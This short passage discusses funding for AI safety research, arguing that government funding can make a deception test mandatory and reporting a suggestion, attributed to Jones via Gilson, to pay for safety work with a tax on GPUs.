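A donor can pay researchers to develop a test for deception, but a government can also require every AI company to run it, so the same research might lower the risk more if a government funds it. A government could also raise new money through taxes. Gilson reports that Jones suggested paying for safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI. The tax would fall on the companies creating the risk and leave the job-training budget untouched.
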